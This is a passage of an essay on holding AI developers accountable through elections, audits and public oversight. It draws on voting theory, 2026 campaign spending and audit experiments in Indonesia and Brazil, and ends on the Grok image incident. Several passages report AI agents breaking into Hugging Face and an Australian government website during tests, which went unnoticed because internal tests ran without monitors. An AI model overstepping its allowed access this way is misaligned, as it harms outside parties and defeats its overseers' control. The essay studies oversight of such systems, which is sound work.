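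| Legislator to regulator | Laws, budgets and hearings | A veto can stop a bill, or a compromise can weaken it |
| Regulator to developer | Requests for records, orders and fines | Officials may lack the staff, the evidence or the legal power |

Candidates can campaign on a policy that the office they seek doesn't control. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that James Talarico won a US Senate seat in Texas in November 2026 after calling for an end to the state's sales-tax exemption for data centres, which could cost Texas a projected $3.3 billion. Only the state legislature can repeal that exemption, and a US senator has no vote there.

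Maine's elected legislators passed a bill to pause data-centre construction until November 2027, but Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. New York's RAISE Act lost its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models during negotiations with the governor.

A long chain also makes it hard to know whom to blame. Suppose a Californian is angry that OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. She could blame the state legislators who excluded safety evaluations from SB 53's reporting rule, the governor who vetoed the stricter SB 1047, or the members of Congress who have passed no general law on frontier AI. Each can blame the others, so the problem of many hands arises again within government.

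### Punishing bad officials or choosing good ones

Political scientists have two main theories of how elections control officials. In the first, voters punish poor performance. In *Incumbent performance and electoral control*, Ferejohn (1986) assumes that all politicians are equally able and selfish, so voters have no reason to believe anyone's promises. Voters set a standard and re-elect the incumbent only if results meet it. But results depend on luck as well as effort, which voters can't see. If a year passes without an AI disaster, voters can't tell whether officials did their jobs or were lucky.

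In Ferejohn's simplest case, the result is the official's effort multiplied by luck, which is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1. The official learns her luck before deciding how hard to work. Suppose keeping her office is worth 0.8 units of effort to her. If voters require a result of 0.4 to reelect her, she will make the effort whenever luck is at least 0.5, because 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. That happens half the time, so voters get 0.2 on average. If they require 0.6, she gives up unless luck is at least 0.75, and their average falls to 0.15. Requiring 0.2 also yields an average of 0.15, because she succeeds three-quarters of the time but produces only 0.2 each time. Voters therefore do worse if they demand too much or too little. Up to a point, they can demand more when the official values the office more.

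Ferejohn's result for divided voters is much bleaker. If each voter cares only about what she receives, an incumbent needs to satisfy only the majority that asks for the least. Voters left out of that majority do better by lowering their demands, and this competition continues until voters ask for nothing. They can avoid this by judging officials on how the whole community is doing. In AI policy, parents might want safer chatbots, writers might want payment for training data, and homeowners might want lower electricity bills. An official could satisfy whichever groups were easiest to satisfy and do nothing about frontier models.

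In the second theory, voters try to choose good officials. Fearon argues that this makes punishment less credible. Ferejohn's voters are willing to dismiss an incumbent after a bad result because the challenger is no worse. Once voters believe that candidates differ, they choose whoever seems likely to do better, so they may keep a competent incumbent after a disaster. She knows this when deciding how hard to work. In *Replacement and Reputation*, Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei (2025) study a model with both good politicians and opportunists. They find that good long-run outcomes are always attainable, but under some conditions voters never fully discipline the opportunists and have to rely on selecting good politicians.

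Selection seems the more promising theory for AI, because voters don't have to wait for a catastrophe before they act. But it requires candidates who differ on AI and voters who can tell them apart.

### When it pays an official to resist

Whichever theory is right, a self-interested official will resist the industry only if

added risk of defeat × value of office > what the industry offers.

Suppose a senator could weaken a popular safety bill. She values another term at $5 million. The industry's allies offer her help she values at $300,000 in return for weakening it, such as friendly advertisements and the prospect of a job later. She breaks even if weakening the bill adds 6 percentage points to her risk of defeat.

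| Her situation | Net added risk from giving in | Risk × value of office | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close race | 8 points | $400,000 | Resists |
| Safe seat | 0.5 points | $25,000 | Gives in |
| Last term | None | $0 | Gives in |
| Close race, and the industry threatens to campaign against her | 3 points | $150,000 | Gives in |

In the last row, angry voters would still add 8 points to her risk if she gave in, but hostile advertisements would add 5 points if she resisted, a difference of only 3. An industry with enough money can therefore win without running the advertisements if she believes they would work.

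Real officials also have convictions, and some will refuse a profitable offer. Officials can also still face electoral pressure in their last term. Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 when he could no longer run for governor, but people already saw him as a likely presidential candidate.

### One vote for every issue

The link between voters and AI policy may be weak because each voter casts only one vote on everything a politician does. Suppose 70 percent of voters want strict rules for AI, but only 2 percent of them would change their vote over it. The other 30 percent want light rules, and 10 percent of them would change their vote because their jobs or investments depend on it. A party would gain 1.4 percent of the electorate by siding with the majority (0.70 × 0.02) and 3 percent by siding with the minority (0.30 × 0.10).

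*Elected Versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley and Coate, 2003) applies this reasoning to the officials who regulate electricity prices. In most American states politicians appoint these regulators, so a voter who dislikes her electricity bill has to weigh it against schools and taxes. In some states voters elect the regulators and can judge them on electricity alone. Besley and Coate expected elected regulators to favour consumers more than appointed ones.

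*Elected versus Appointed Regulators* (Besley, 2002) summarises results from an earlier version of a study comparing 40 states that kept the same method of choosing regulators from 1960 to 1997. Households in states with elected regulators paid about $60 a year less, at 1992 prices, after adjustments for costs and other differences between the states. Elected regulators were also less likely to let companies pass on higher costs. But because no state switched methods, the study could only compare different states, and those that choose to elect regulators may differ in ways the adjustments missed. Several older studies had found little difference between elected and appointed regulators.

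In November 2025, Georgia voters replaced two Republican members of the state's utility commission with Democrats. *The under-the-radar factor that helped Democrats win* (Goldman, 2025) links the result to data centres.

Besley also reports that states with elected regulators had more power cuts between 1984 and 1997, which may mean that companies there invested less. Customers see the price on every bill but notice a neglected power line only when it fails. An elected AI commissioner could likewise have an incentive to favour cheap, capable products over safety work that few people see. Developers could also fund the commissioner's campaign.

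The best reply to the bundling argument is that even a small group of voters can influence policy on an issue if it cares intensely. In *How Elections Matter*, List and Sturm (2006) compared the environmental policies of US governors who could run again with those of governors in their last permitted term. Once governors could not run again, they became less green in states with many committed environmentalists and greener in states with few. Governors who could still run were evidently adjusting a secondary policy to win single-issue voters, and they did so less when they had overwhelming support.

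AI safety could work the same way. About 2 percent of voters might influence a senator in a close race if they really would change their votes over the issue. They would have little effect in a safe seat, and a similar number of voters on the other side could cancel them out.

### Relief wins more votes than prevention

Most of what a good AI regulator does is prevention, and there is some evidence that voters don't reward it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) studied natural disasters across roughly 3,100 American counties and five presidential elections, from 1988 to 2004. They tested whether the president's party did better in a county when the federal government had spent more there in the previous three years. They compared each county with itself over time and adjusted for national swings, so a county's usual loyalties could not explain the result.

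Increasing disaster relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county gained the president's party about 0.8 percentage points of the vote there. Spending on preparedness, such as flood control, had no detectable effect on the vote, although each dollar prevented more than $7 of damage over the next election cycle and about $15 in the long run. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

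Voters rewarded disaster relief only when it came as direct payments to individuals, not as grants to local governments for clearing debris. This suggests they may not reward spending on AI safety, which benefits everyone a little but pays no one directly. A senator who funds an inspection that prevents a cyberattack also can't show voters that the attack would have happened.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, dispute the idea that voters don't care about disaster prevention. In two national surveys, a large majority of Americans supported more spending on it, even if it meant higher taxes or less relief, and favoured hypothetical candidates who provided it. Ballot measures on prevention also passed as often as other measures. Gilens and colleagues suggest that voters rarely hear about preparedness spending, and they cite research showing that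 state legislators underestimate how much their constituents want it.

The two findings are compatible because Healy and Malhotra measured real votes but not what voters knew, while the surveys told people what each candidate had done. Voters probably value prevention when they know about it but seldom hear of it. Brazilian voters did punish corrupt mayors when auditors published their findings before an election. Officials who want credit for overseeing AI therefore have to publicise what they inspected and found, but most now publish very little.

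### Candidates changed position before the vote

Election results can understate the power of elections, because politicians try to adopt popular positions before anyone votes. By August 2026 candidates from both parties were trying to distance themselves from data centres their own leaders had courted, according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026). Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) describes advertisements from both parties that accused opponents of ignoring local concerns about electricity, water and jobs.

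Some officials also changed policy. On 21 September Texas's Republican governor, Greg Abbott, told the state's environmental regulator to halt data-centre permits, though he had presided over the building boom. He still lost in November to a Democrat, Gina Hinojosa, who blamed him for the boom's speed. The threat of the election had changed policy six weeks before the vote, but the change didn't persuade enough Texans, whether because it came too late or for other reasons.

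Ferejohn's warning about promises still applies. Hinojosa campaigned for a moratorium that would end once Texas had new laws to protect its water, air, power supply and landowners. Stanciuc (2026) notes in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that lawmakers would have to pass those laws before their session closes in mid-2027. If they don't, they and the governor can blame each other.

### The primary that AI money made famous

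The clearest attempt to punish a politician over AI rules came in New York, where Alex Bores, a state assembly member who co-wrote the RAISE Act, ran for Congress in the 12th District. Two networks of super PACs, political committees that can spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates, opposed each other in the June 2026 Democratic primary.

Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. Its main donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher,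 who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Nobody can tell from this one race whether the attacks defeated Bores. Almost twice as much money went to supporting him as to opposing him, so industry spending alone probably doesn't explain the result. Voters may have preferred Lasher for reasons unrelated to AI. Lasher was also not an opponent of AI safety, so the result is a poor guide to what the district's voters think about regulation.

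Other state legislators may still be wary of sponsoring similar bills. Doing so could bring $8 million of hostile advertising, and they can't be sure that $15 million of support would follow or that it would be enough for them to win.

People at OpenAI and Anthropic helped pay for a contest to choose a lawmaker who would oversee both companies. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic bars a nonprofit linked to Public First from spending its donations on elections, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PAC network himself. These contributions are awkward for accountability because they let a developer's allies help choose who will judge it, much as a company chooses its own auditor. They are legal, and Public First's goal of stricter rules may well be in the public interest.

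### How much did the AI industry spend?

Reports on the midterms give very different totals, mostly because they count different things.

| Amount | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $250 million | Cryptocurrency and AI super PACs together | White |
| About $170 million | Cryptocurrency alone | White |
| $79 million | AI super PACs, in 68 House and Senate seats | Stan |
| $50.7 million | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | Sledge |
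| About $10 million | Leading the Future, general election only | Stan |

*Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives the first total, and *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the figure for cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency and AI spending add up to $249 million, so the three largest figures are consistent. The two smaller figures are parts of the $79 million.

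The sources differ slightly on spending in single races. Sledge puts the two networks' spending on Bores at $21.3 million, while Stan's figures add up to about $23 million. In South Carolina's Senate race, Stan counts $4.8 million from two groups linked to Leading the Future in support of the Republican, Darline Graham, while White counts nearly $4.1 million. Late filings might explain some of the gaps, and neither changes the conclusions.

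The network spent more on South Carolina than on any other competitive race in November, and its preferred candidate lost. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline". Leading the Future spent most of its other general-election money on safe seats. White calls this a "back the winners" strategy, which lets a group reward friends and report a high success rate without changing any results. Shortly before the election, Sledge found that only 5 percent of AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

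White also reports that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called. That record is weak evidence about AI, because more than $64 million of the $74.7 million spent on the losing side was cryptocurrency money in a single Ohio race.

### A Democratic wave explains much of it

Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and won Senate seats in Kansas, Iowa and Texas. When a party does that well, the other party's candidates lose regardless of who pays for their advertisements.

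Stan relays Fortune's finding that in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either the AI industry or the pro-regulation camp lost. In Alabama, for example, Public First's network spent $960,000 to help a Republican in a primary, and he lost in November in a district redrawn to favor his party. If voters had mainly been punishing candidates for siding with the AI industry, Republicans with money from the pro-regulation camp should have done better than the rest. One of that camp's successes was the defeat of a Republican in Colorado, which the wave could also explain.

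AI may have contributed to the wave. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami’s Clearest Takeaway*, gives hostility to data centres a central role. In an NBC News exit poll that Stanciuc cites, 56 percent of voters rated AI and data centres as a major or crucial influence on their choice for Congress. But people aren't very reliable judges of why they voted a certain way, and many would probably have called several other issues major factors too. A better test would compare Democrats who campaigned on AI with similar Democrats who did not.

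The losses may still weaken the industry's threats. The hypothetical senator in a close race gave in because she thought hostile advertising would add 5 points to her risk of defeat. If the midterms persuade her that it would add only 1 point, giving in would carry a net risk of 7 points, worth $350,000, and she would resist. But Leading the Future ended the campaign with just over $20 million, so she couldn't ignore it entirely.

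### Direct votes on data centres

Ballot measures avoid bundling because voters decide one question at a time. On 3 November voters reportedly sided against AI data centres in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, 21 of them in Ohio. A wave in congressional races does not convincingly explain a pattern that held in so many places. In the NBC exit poll, 76 percent of voters said they would oppose a new data centre in their community.

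"Rejected" covers several different decisions, however. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's description of measures that would restrict construction "in different ways". Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, which binds future city councils until voters change it. Janesville, Wisconsin, voted on whether the city must get voters' approval before allowing a project costing more than $450 million on a former General Motors site, according to Ballotpedia. Such a rule does not cancel any project by itself, and voters can still approve one later. The one exception to the rejections was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters turned down an extra review for industrial projects.

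Residents of Piqua, Ohio, recalled the mayor and two city commissioners for backing a $1 billion Meta data centre. A recall does not automatically undo a permit or a contract, but any official who takes over knows why their predecessor was recalled.

A town is a fairly good forum for judging a building. Residents can see the site, and they suffer from the noise or the higher bills. The company has to ask permission before it builds, and officials can question it at public hearings. The town can then refuse permission, which is a stronger sanction than most AI regulators have.

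None of this affects the model itself, because a city's powers cover land, water and local services, and generally not how a company tests its software. If Edgewater keeps a data centre out, the developer can train the same model in another state and offer it to Edgewater's residents the same day. The voters were mostly not trying to judge models. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

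Enough local refusals could still slow AI development. Stanciuc cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that states likely to restrict data centres hold about 45 percent of planned US capacity. A shortage of computing power would hurt developers far more than a $1 million fine, but it would hurt careful and careless ones alike. Anthropic is due to be the main user of a 6,400-megawatt site in Texas, and a moratorium there would harm the company just as much if its safety tests were excellent as if they were poor. The threat of a moratorium therefore gives developers no reason to test their models better.

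Direct votes could do more at state level than locally. In 2020 Californians approved Proposition 24, which strengthened the state's privacy law and created an agency to enforce it. A similar measure could require audits of frontier models or let officials demand monitoring logs. It would need many signatures and an expensive campaign, and developers could spend heavily against it. So far, statewide campaigners have also targeted data centres. Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* describes a proposed Ohio initiative to ban data centres that use more than 25 megawatts, which needed 413,487 valid signatures.

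### Borders and election dates

Most people who use American AI can't vote in American elections. When the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, they had no say over the officials who gave the order. Europeans at least elect a parliament that helped write the AI Act. A small country can pass its own law, but a developer that earns little there may leave the market or, like Clearview, ignore the fines. Its citizens might benefit from stricter American rules, since developers often sell the same model everywhere, but they would depend on American voters to want the same protection.

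American voters also have to wait. House members face election every two years, presidents every four and senators every six, while frontier developers often release several models in a single year. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, voters happened to have an election within four months, but only about a third of the Senate was on the ballot. Ted Cruz blocked the bill to give federal reviewers 45 days with each new model, but Texans can't vote on his seat until 2030.

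## Experiments that set one kind of oversight against another

Nobody appears to have run an experiment that compares these forums on AI developers. There are only a handful of frontier developers, and a government is unlikely to exempt a random half of them from oversight. The best causal evidence comes from public administration, where researchers have compared kinds of oversight across hundreds of villages and towns. (The Gujarat experiment is similar, but it compared two ways of hiring auditors rather than two kinds of forum.) The officials in these studies were spending public money on goods such as roads and medicine, so the results may not apply to companies that train AI models.

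### Auditors and villagers in Indonesia

The closest thing to a direct comparison of government inspectors and the public as overseers was an experiment on Java in 2003 and 2004. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages that were each about to surface a dirt road, at an average cost of about $8,900. A local team bought the materials, hired the workers and had to account for the money at public meetings.

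Before construction began, Olken's staff told a random group of villages that the government's audit agency would certainly audit them, compared with the usual chance of about 4 percent. Separately, the staff tried to get more villagers to question the team. In some villages they sent 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings, because Javanese villagers consider it rude to attend uninvited and the village head could otherwise invite only his supporters. In others they attached an anonymous comment form to each invitation and read a summary of the replies at the meeting.

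To measure theft, engineers dug ten holes in each finished road and estimated how much sand, rock and gravel it contained. Surveyors asked suppliers about prices and villagers about wages. Olken then compared the estimated cost with what the village claimed to have spent. Because some sand always blows off the truck, he also built four short test roads to measure how much material is lost without theft. On average, about 24 percent of the spending was missing.

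The table shows how much each change raised or lowered the missing share, in percentage points:

| Change | Materials and unskilled labour together | Materials | Unskilled labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain audit | −8.5 | −7.8 | −7.7 |
| Invitations | −2.1 | +1.4 | −18.7 |
| Invitations and comment forms | −2.2 | −2.8 | −9.9 |

Of these figures, only the audits' overall effect and the invitations' effect on labour come close to statistical significance, narrowly missing the usual 5 percent threshold. When Olken includes culverts and other works built alongside the roads, the audits' estimated effect is 9.1 percentage points, and the evidence for it is stronger. Either way, making an audit certain reduced missing spending by about 30 percent.

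The invitations raised attendance by about 40 percent, but the newcomers seem to have defended mainly their own wages. A labourer could recover missing pay by speaking up, whereas a road with too little gravel harms each villager only slightly. Villagers' suspicions tracked overpriced materials better than missing wages, so ignorance probably doesn't explain the difference. Because materials made up about two-thirds of a road's cost, protecting wages saved little overall.

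The comment forms reduced missing spending by 5 to 9 percentage points when schools distributed them, but had no visible effect when neighbourhood heads did. The heads apparently gave the forms to people who would comment favourably. California's law has a similar weakness, since the developer itself runs the anonymous channel that the law requires for safety complaints.

Olken's experiment is better evidence for audits that inform the public than for audits that replace public oversight. The auditors read their findings aloud to the village, and their effect was greatest where the village head faced re-election within two years. In those villages, the missing share fell to about 6 percent. The experiment does not by itself show that audits work better than public oversight, because it changed auditing much more than it changed participation. It raised the chance of an audit from almost nothing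 to certainty, while the villages without invitations already held public meetings.

Even when an audit was certain, about 19 percent of the spending went missing. The auditors found a problem in 90 percent of the villages, but usually one such as a lost receipt or an improper tender, which doesn't prove theft. Project leaders may also have switched to giving jobs to relatives, which the auditors weren't checking. In audited villages, relatives of the project's head were about 14 percentage points more likely to get paid work on the road.

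### Published audits and re-election in Brazil

In 2003, Brazil's federal government began auditing how municipalities chosen by public lottery spent federal money, and publishing the results. *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) compared 205 first-term mayors whose municipalities were audited before the October 2004 election with 168 whose municipalities were audited afterwards. Because a lottery decided the order of the audits, the two groups should have been alike in other respects.

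On average, an audit released before the election made no significant difference to a mayor's chance of winning, but the effect depended on how many violations it reported. Ferraz and Finan counted violations such as rigged bidding, diverted money and inflated invoices. Two reported violations lowered the chance of re-election by 7 percentage points, and three by almost 14, compared with mayors of equally corrupt municipalities whose reports came out after the vote.

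The effects were larger where people could hear about the audit on local radio. In a municipality with one AM station, two violations lowered the mayor's chance of re-election by 11 percentage points, while a clean report raised it by 17. Voters had evidently assumed their mayor was somewhat corrupt, so a clean report improved their opinion.

Voters often heard about the audit findings from a candidate running against the mayor. In the small city of Viçosa, the challenger publicised the audit with pamphlets and a large screen in the town centre, and the mayor lost by 200 votes. Another mayor complained before the election, "We knew that the opposition party would exploit this information."

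The result is less solid than its fame suggests. The estimate of 7 points for each additional violation leaves out 11 municipalities with more than five violations. Including them lowers the estimate to about 4 points, which is no longer statistically significant. The lottery also didn't decide which places had radio stations. The radio result held up after Ferraz and Finan adjusted for education, income and population density, but places with a station may differ in ways they couldn't measure.

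### What made mayors steal less

Voting out a corrupt mayor doesn't guarantee that the next one is honest, so *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) examined what happened after the audits. The lottery selected some municipalities more than once. Within each later round, the study compared municipalities that had been audited before with those being audited for the first time. Previously audited municipalities had about 8 percent less corruption, and a past audit raised the likelihood of later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a mayor's conviction, by 20 percent.

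This happened even though audits were fairly rare. According to J-PAL's *The Impact of Exposing Corrupt Politicians through Government Audits in Brazil*, a summary by a research network that promotes randomised trials, a municipality had a 1.3 percent chance of selection in each lottery. Over a mayor's whole term the chance was between 8.6 and 26.4 percent, depending on the state. Mayors couldn't easily work out these odds, and seem to have raised their estimate of the risk after a nearby audit. Each additional audited neighbour reduced corruption by 7.5 percent in municipalities with AM radio, but J-PAL reports no such effect in those without local media.

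An audit could reduce corruption by making mayors fear prosecution, by making them fear losing votes, or by helping voters keep honest mayors in office. In a 2017 version of the paper, Avis and colleagues used a statistical model to separate these effects. They attributed about 72 percent of the reduction to fear of prosecution, 28 percent to fear of losing votes and less than 1 percent to voters selecting better mayors.

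"Legal" is a slightly misleading label, because the category also covers damage to a mayor's reputation that has nothing to do with elections. The study also had little chance of detecting selection effects, since only about 3 percent of the mayors in the sample were serving a second term after an audit in their first. A direct comparison of groups of mayors in the 2016 draft, made without the full model, could not rule out sizeable electoral effects. The 72 percent is the best available estimate, but it depends on the model's assumptions. It is consistent with the draft's finding that the increase in legal action was concentrated in places with a local court.

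### Why other voters ignored the news

Later trials weaken the evidence for electoral accountability. Dunning, Grossman and colleagues coordinated Metaketa I, a project in which independent teams designed seven trials for six countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America, and agreed on how to combine the results before seeing any data. The teams gave voters information about politicians' performance before an election, for example in leaflets, videos or text messages. Their combined results, reported in *Voter information campaigns and political accountability* (2019), showed no evidence that such campaigns changed how people voted, whether the news was good or bad.

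In one trial, in the Brazilian state of Pernambuco, Taylor Boas, Daniel Hidalgo and Marcus Melo told voters whether government auditors had approved or rejected their mayor's accounts. Voters said in a survey that they would punish a hypothetical mayor whose accounts had been rejected, but they didn't punish their own mayor when they were given the same news.

Part of the explanation may be how the news arrived. A leaflet from a stranger reaches one household, but a radio broadcast reaches a whole town, and listeners know that their neighbours heard it too. This gives opponents a reason to campaign on the news. Similarly, at the village meetings Olken studied, the comment forms didn't bring more corruption problems into the discussion than invitations alone, but they made villagers more likely to take serious action, perhaps because people learned that others agreed with them.

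The content differed as well. A federal report that a mayor had used fake receipts is more damaging than a notice that an office rejected some accounts. Some of the Metaketa trials covered the quality of public services rather than corruption.

The Metaketa result deserves more weight as evidence of what information does by itself, because it combines several trials under rules the teams fixed in advance. Ferraz and Finan studied a single election, and their main estimate is sensitive to a few municipalities. But they studied official findings that rivals and broadcasters could use, which are more powerful than a leaflet. An AI regulator that posts its findings on a website will probably influence few votes unless a candidate or a large media outlet publicizes them. This is a further obstacle for officials who do preventive work, which Healy and Malhotra found voters seldom reward.

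### Patrols and alarms

The Indonesian and Brazilian auditors looked for wrongdoing themselves, while the comment forms relied on villagers to report it. Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz gave these approaches their usual names in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), an article on how the US Congress supervises government agencies. In "police-patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine what agencies do, complain and seek a remedy, and it intervenes when they complain.

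McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress sensibly preferred alarms, which rely on the people affected to report violations, to patrols, in which legislators look for violations themselves. They were replying to critics who had accused Congress of neglecting oversight because it held few patrols. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time examining conduct that bothers nobody, and they still miss most violations because they see only a sample. With an alarm, the people affected search for violations at their own expense, and legislators get the credit for helping them.

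Complaints can reveal problems that a sample misses. An inspector who checks 20 of a developer's 400 internal tests has a 5 percent chance of seeing any particular one, while a complaint could be about any of the 400. But somebody has to notice the problem, recognise that it matters, have a reason to report it and feel safe doing so. Java's labourers met those conditions for problems with their wages, but few villagers did for problems with gravel. Job applicants in New York rarely even notice a problem when software rejects them.

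The prospect of an audit also deters misconduct, even when the audit is not certain. Olken's engineers measured the roads before the final round of audits, and he found no significant difference between villages that auditors had already visited once and villages still waiting for their first visit. Avis and colleagues describe a study by Yves Zamboni and Stephan Litschig in which Brazil's audit agency told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them, chosen at random, a year later. The share of purchases involving waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent.

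For AI, alarms suit harms to an identifiable person who can see them, such as a customer whom a chatbot has defamed. They work poorly when a model behaves dangerously in a laboratory, where the only witnesses are employees. Hugging Face raised the alarm when OpenAI's models broke into it, but the harm had already happened. Auditors on patrol could have looked at the monitoring logs in May. However, patrols might not have affected OpenAI as they would a village head, because the two differ in several ways.

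### What carries over to frontier developers

Olken could check his results because engineers could dig up the roads afterwards. Some of an AI developer's conduct can also be measured after the fact. An inspector can count how many internal tests ran without monitors, and digital logs may be easier to sample than gravel, provided that the company kept them. But inspectors have no comparable way to measure the risk that a model will one day cause a catastrophe.

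Inspectors would therefore have to judge risk largely from procedures and records. The Indonesian evidence is mildly encouraging. Villages that scored well on the auditors' paperwork checklist had less money missing, by 5.5 points for each standard deviation, whereas the auditors' scores for the physical work did not predict theft. However, Olken knew this only because his engineers had measured the roads independently. No one has yet shown that developers with well-kept safety records build safer models. This lack of evidence weakens the case for AI audits, but it weakens the case for relying on voters and outside groups even more, because they usually can't see the records.

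Unlike AI developers, mayors also face a local electorate. The lack of voters could seriously weaken AI audits, since audits worked much better in Indonesian villages with an election coming. If the Brazilian estimates are right, though, most of the effect came from legal penalties and reputational damage, which a company can also face. AI audits could then remain largely effective without voters, as long as courts or regulators act on the findings. Neither voters nor legal penalties back up audits under the White House accord, so these studies give little reason to expect much from them. The Brazilian sanctions also fell on the mayor personally, while most penalties in AI law fall on the company.

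Brazil's auditors also knew what a sound account looks like. In São Francisco do Conde, in the state of Bahia, they found that the municipality had paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million, judging by similar projects. They later learned that the builder had given the mayor's family an apartment. Nobody has comparable benchmarks for acceptable risk from a frontier model. Even METR's reviewers doubted that their methods would have detected a higher risk at Anthropic.

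This problem affects audits of risk much more than audits of promises, because an inspector doesn't need a theory of AI risk to check whether a company ran the tests it said it ran. The problem also affects alarms, because an employee will find it hard to report a breach when there is no written standard.

The Brazilian audits reduced corruption but had no detectable effect on mismanagement, such as misfiled documents or badly stored supplies. The threat of an audit can deter theft without making a disorganised official competent. The failures before the Hugging Face break-in look more like mismanagement, because OpenAI's staff saw the warning signs and misjudged them, and nobody seems to have been enriching themselves. Fear of an audit might therefore improve safety less than it improved honesty in Brazil, though the 2016 estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall in mismanagement of about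 10 percent. A well-funded laboratory may also find it easier than a small town to fix its procedures. Where mismanagement is the problem, an inspector who helps staff understand what they have overlooked could do more good than one who only threatens them.

There are so few frontier developers that a regulator could visit every one, whereas Brazil had thousands of municipalities and had to hold a lottery. Money wouldn't be the main obstacle. Each Indonesian audit cost about $335, nearly 4 percent of the average project. The same share of a hypothetical developer's $5 billion annual spending would be about $190 million, enough to pay for far more inspection than anyone now carries out. But the same few inspectors would keep meeting the same few companies. Olken warned that villages might learn to bribe auditors they dealt with repeatedly, and suggested rotating them. Rotation would also guard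 against the deference that bank examiners have shown.

Inspectors would also have to be unpredictable about what they check. Brazilian mayors couldn't tell which programmes auditors would examine, and Avis and colleagues found no sign that the mayors moved their corruption elsewhere. In Indonesia, the auditors didn't check hiring, and relatives got more of the jobs. A developer that knows which tests an inspector will examine could meet the standard on those and neglect the rest.

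A regulator with enough legal power could test some of this. It could randomly choose half the teams at each developer, tell them that it will inspect the logs of all their internal tests for six months, and then collect every team's logs to compare how complete they are. Word would spread inside each company, so the other teams might also keep better logs, which would make the effect look smaller than it was. Olken assigned audits to whole subdistricts to avoid this problem, but there are too few AI developers for a regulator to learn much by assigning inspections to whole companies. The experiment would also measure only whether the threat of inspection improves record-keeping, not whether better records make the models safer.

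## Two AI incidents followed through every forum

Mayors and village road teams are only roughly comparable to AI developers, so this section follows two real AI incidents from one forum to the next. In the first, the chatbot Grok publicly posted sexualised pictures of real people on the social network X. In the second, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website during a test, and OpenAI seems not to have noticed for almost two months.

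### Grok's pictures

Elon Musk's xAI makes Grok and owned X when the incident began. In August 2025, xAI had added a "spicy" mode for suggestive material to Grok's image tool, although its usage policy banned pornographic likenesses of real people. In late December, X began letting any user have Grok edit a picture posted by someone else, without asking the person who posted it. Users told Grok to put women in bikinis or remove their clothes, and Grok posted the results as public replies. Some of the pictures showed children.

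xAI has not made public any safety review of this feature, so it is unknown whether anyone tested for such requests. They were easy to foresee, since "nudify" apps were already notorious. CNN reported in January that Musk had objected to restrictions on the image tool, and that three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the preceding weeks. A larger team might have objected to the feature, but it would still have needed a manager willing to listen.

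X's first response was to threaten its users. Anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to a statement quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The company changed the product only later, as regulators and governments began to act:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
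| Late December 2025 | Sexualised edits spread on X |
| 2 January 2026 | Reuters publishes a first count |
| 5 January | Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, asks X for an explanation |
| 9 January | X limits Grok's image replies to paying subscribers |
| 10–11 January | Indonesia and Malaysia block Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| 14 January | X says Grok will no longer edit real people into revealing clothes; California opens an investigation |
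| 26 January | The European Commission opens a case against X |
| 26 March | An Amsterdam court orders xAI to stop making such images of people in the Netherlands |
| 14 October | Ofcom narrows its investigation, which remains open |

### What outsiders could count

Reuters watched X for ten minutes on 2 January and saw 102 requests to put people in bikinis, at least 21 of which Grok complied with fully. AI Forensics, a Paris nonprofit, collected about 20,000 of Grok's images from the last week of December and found that 53 percent showed people in minimal clothing. Genevieve Oh, an independent researcher, counted roughly 6,700 sexualised images an hour over one day in early January.

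The most widely quoted figure came from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which X had sued in 2023. It drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok posted between 29 December and 8 January, and estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of those seemed to show children.

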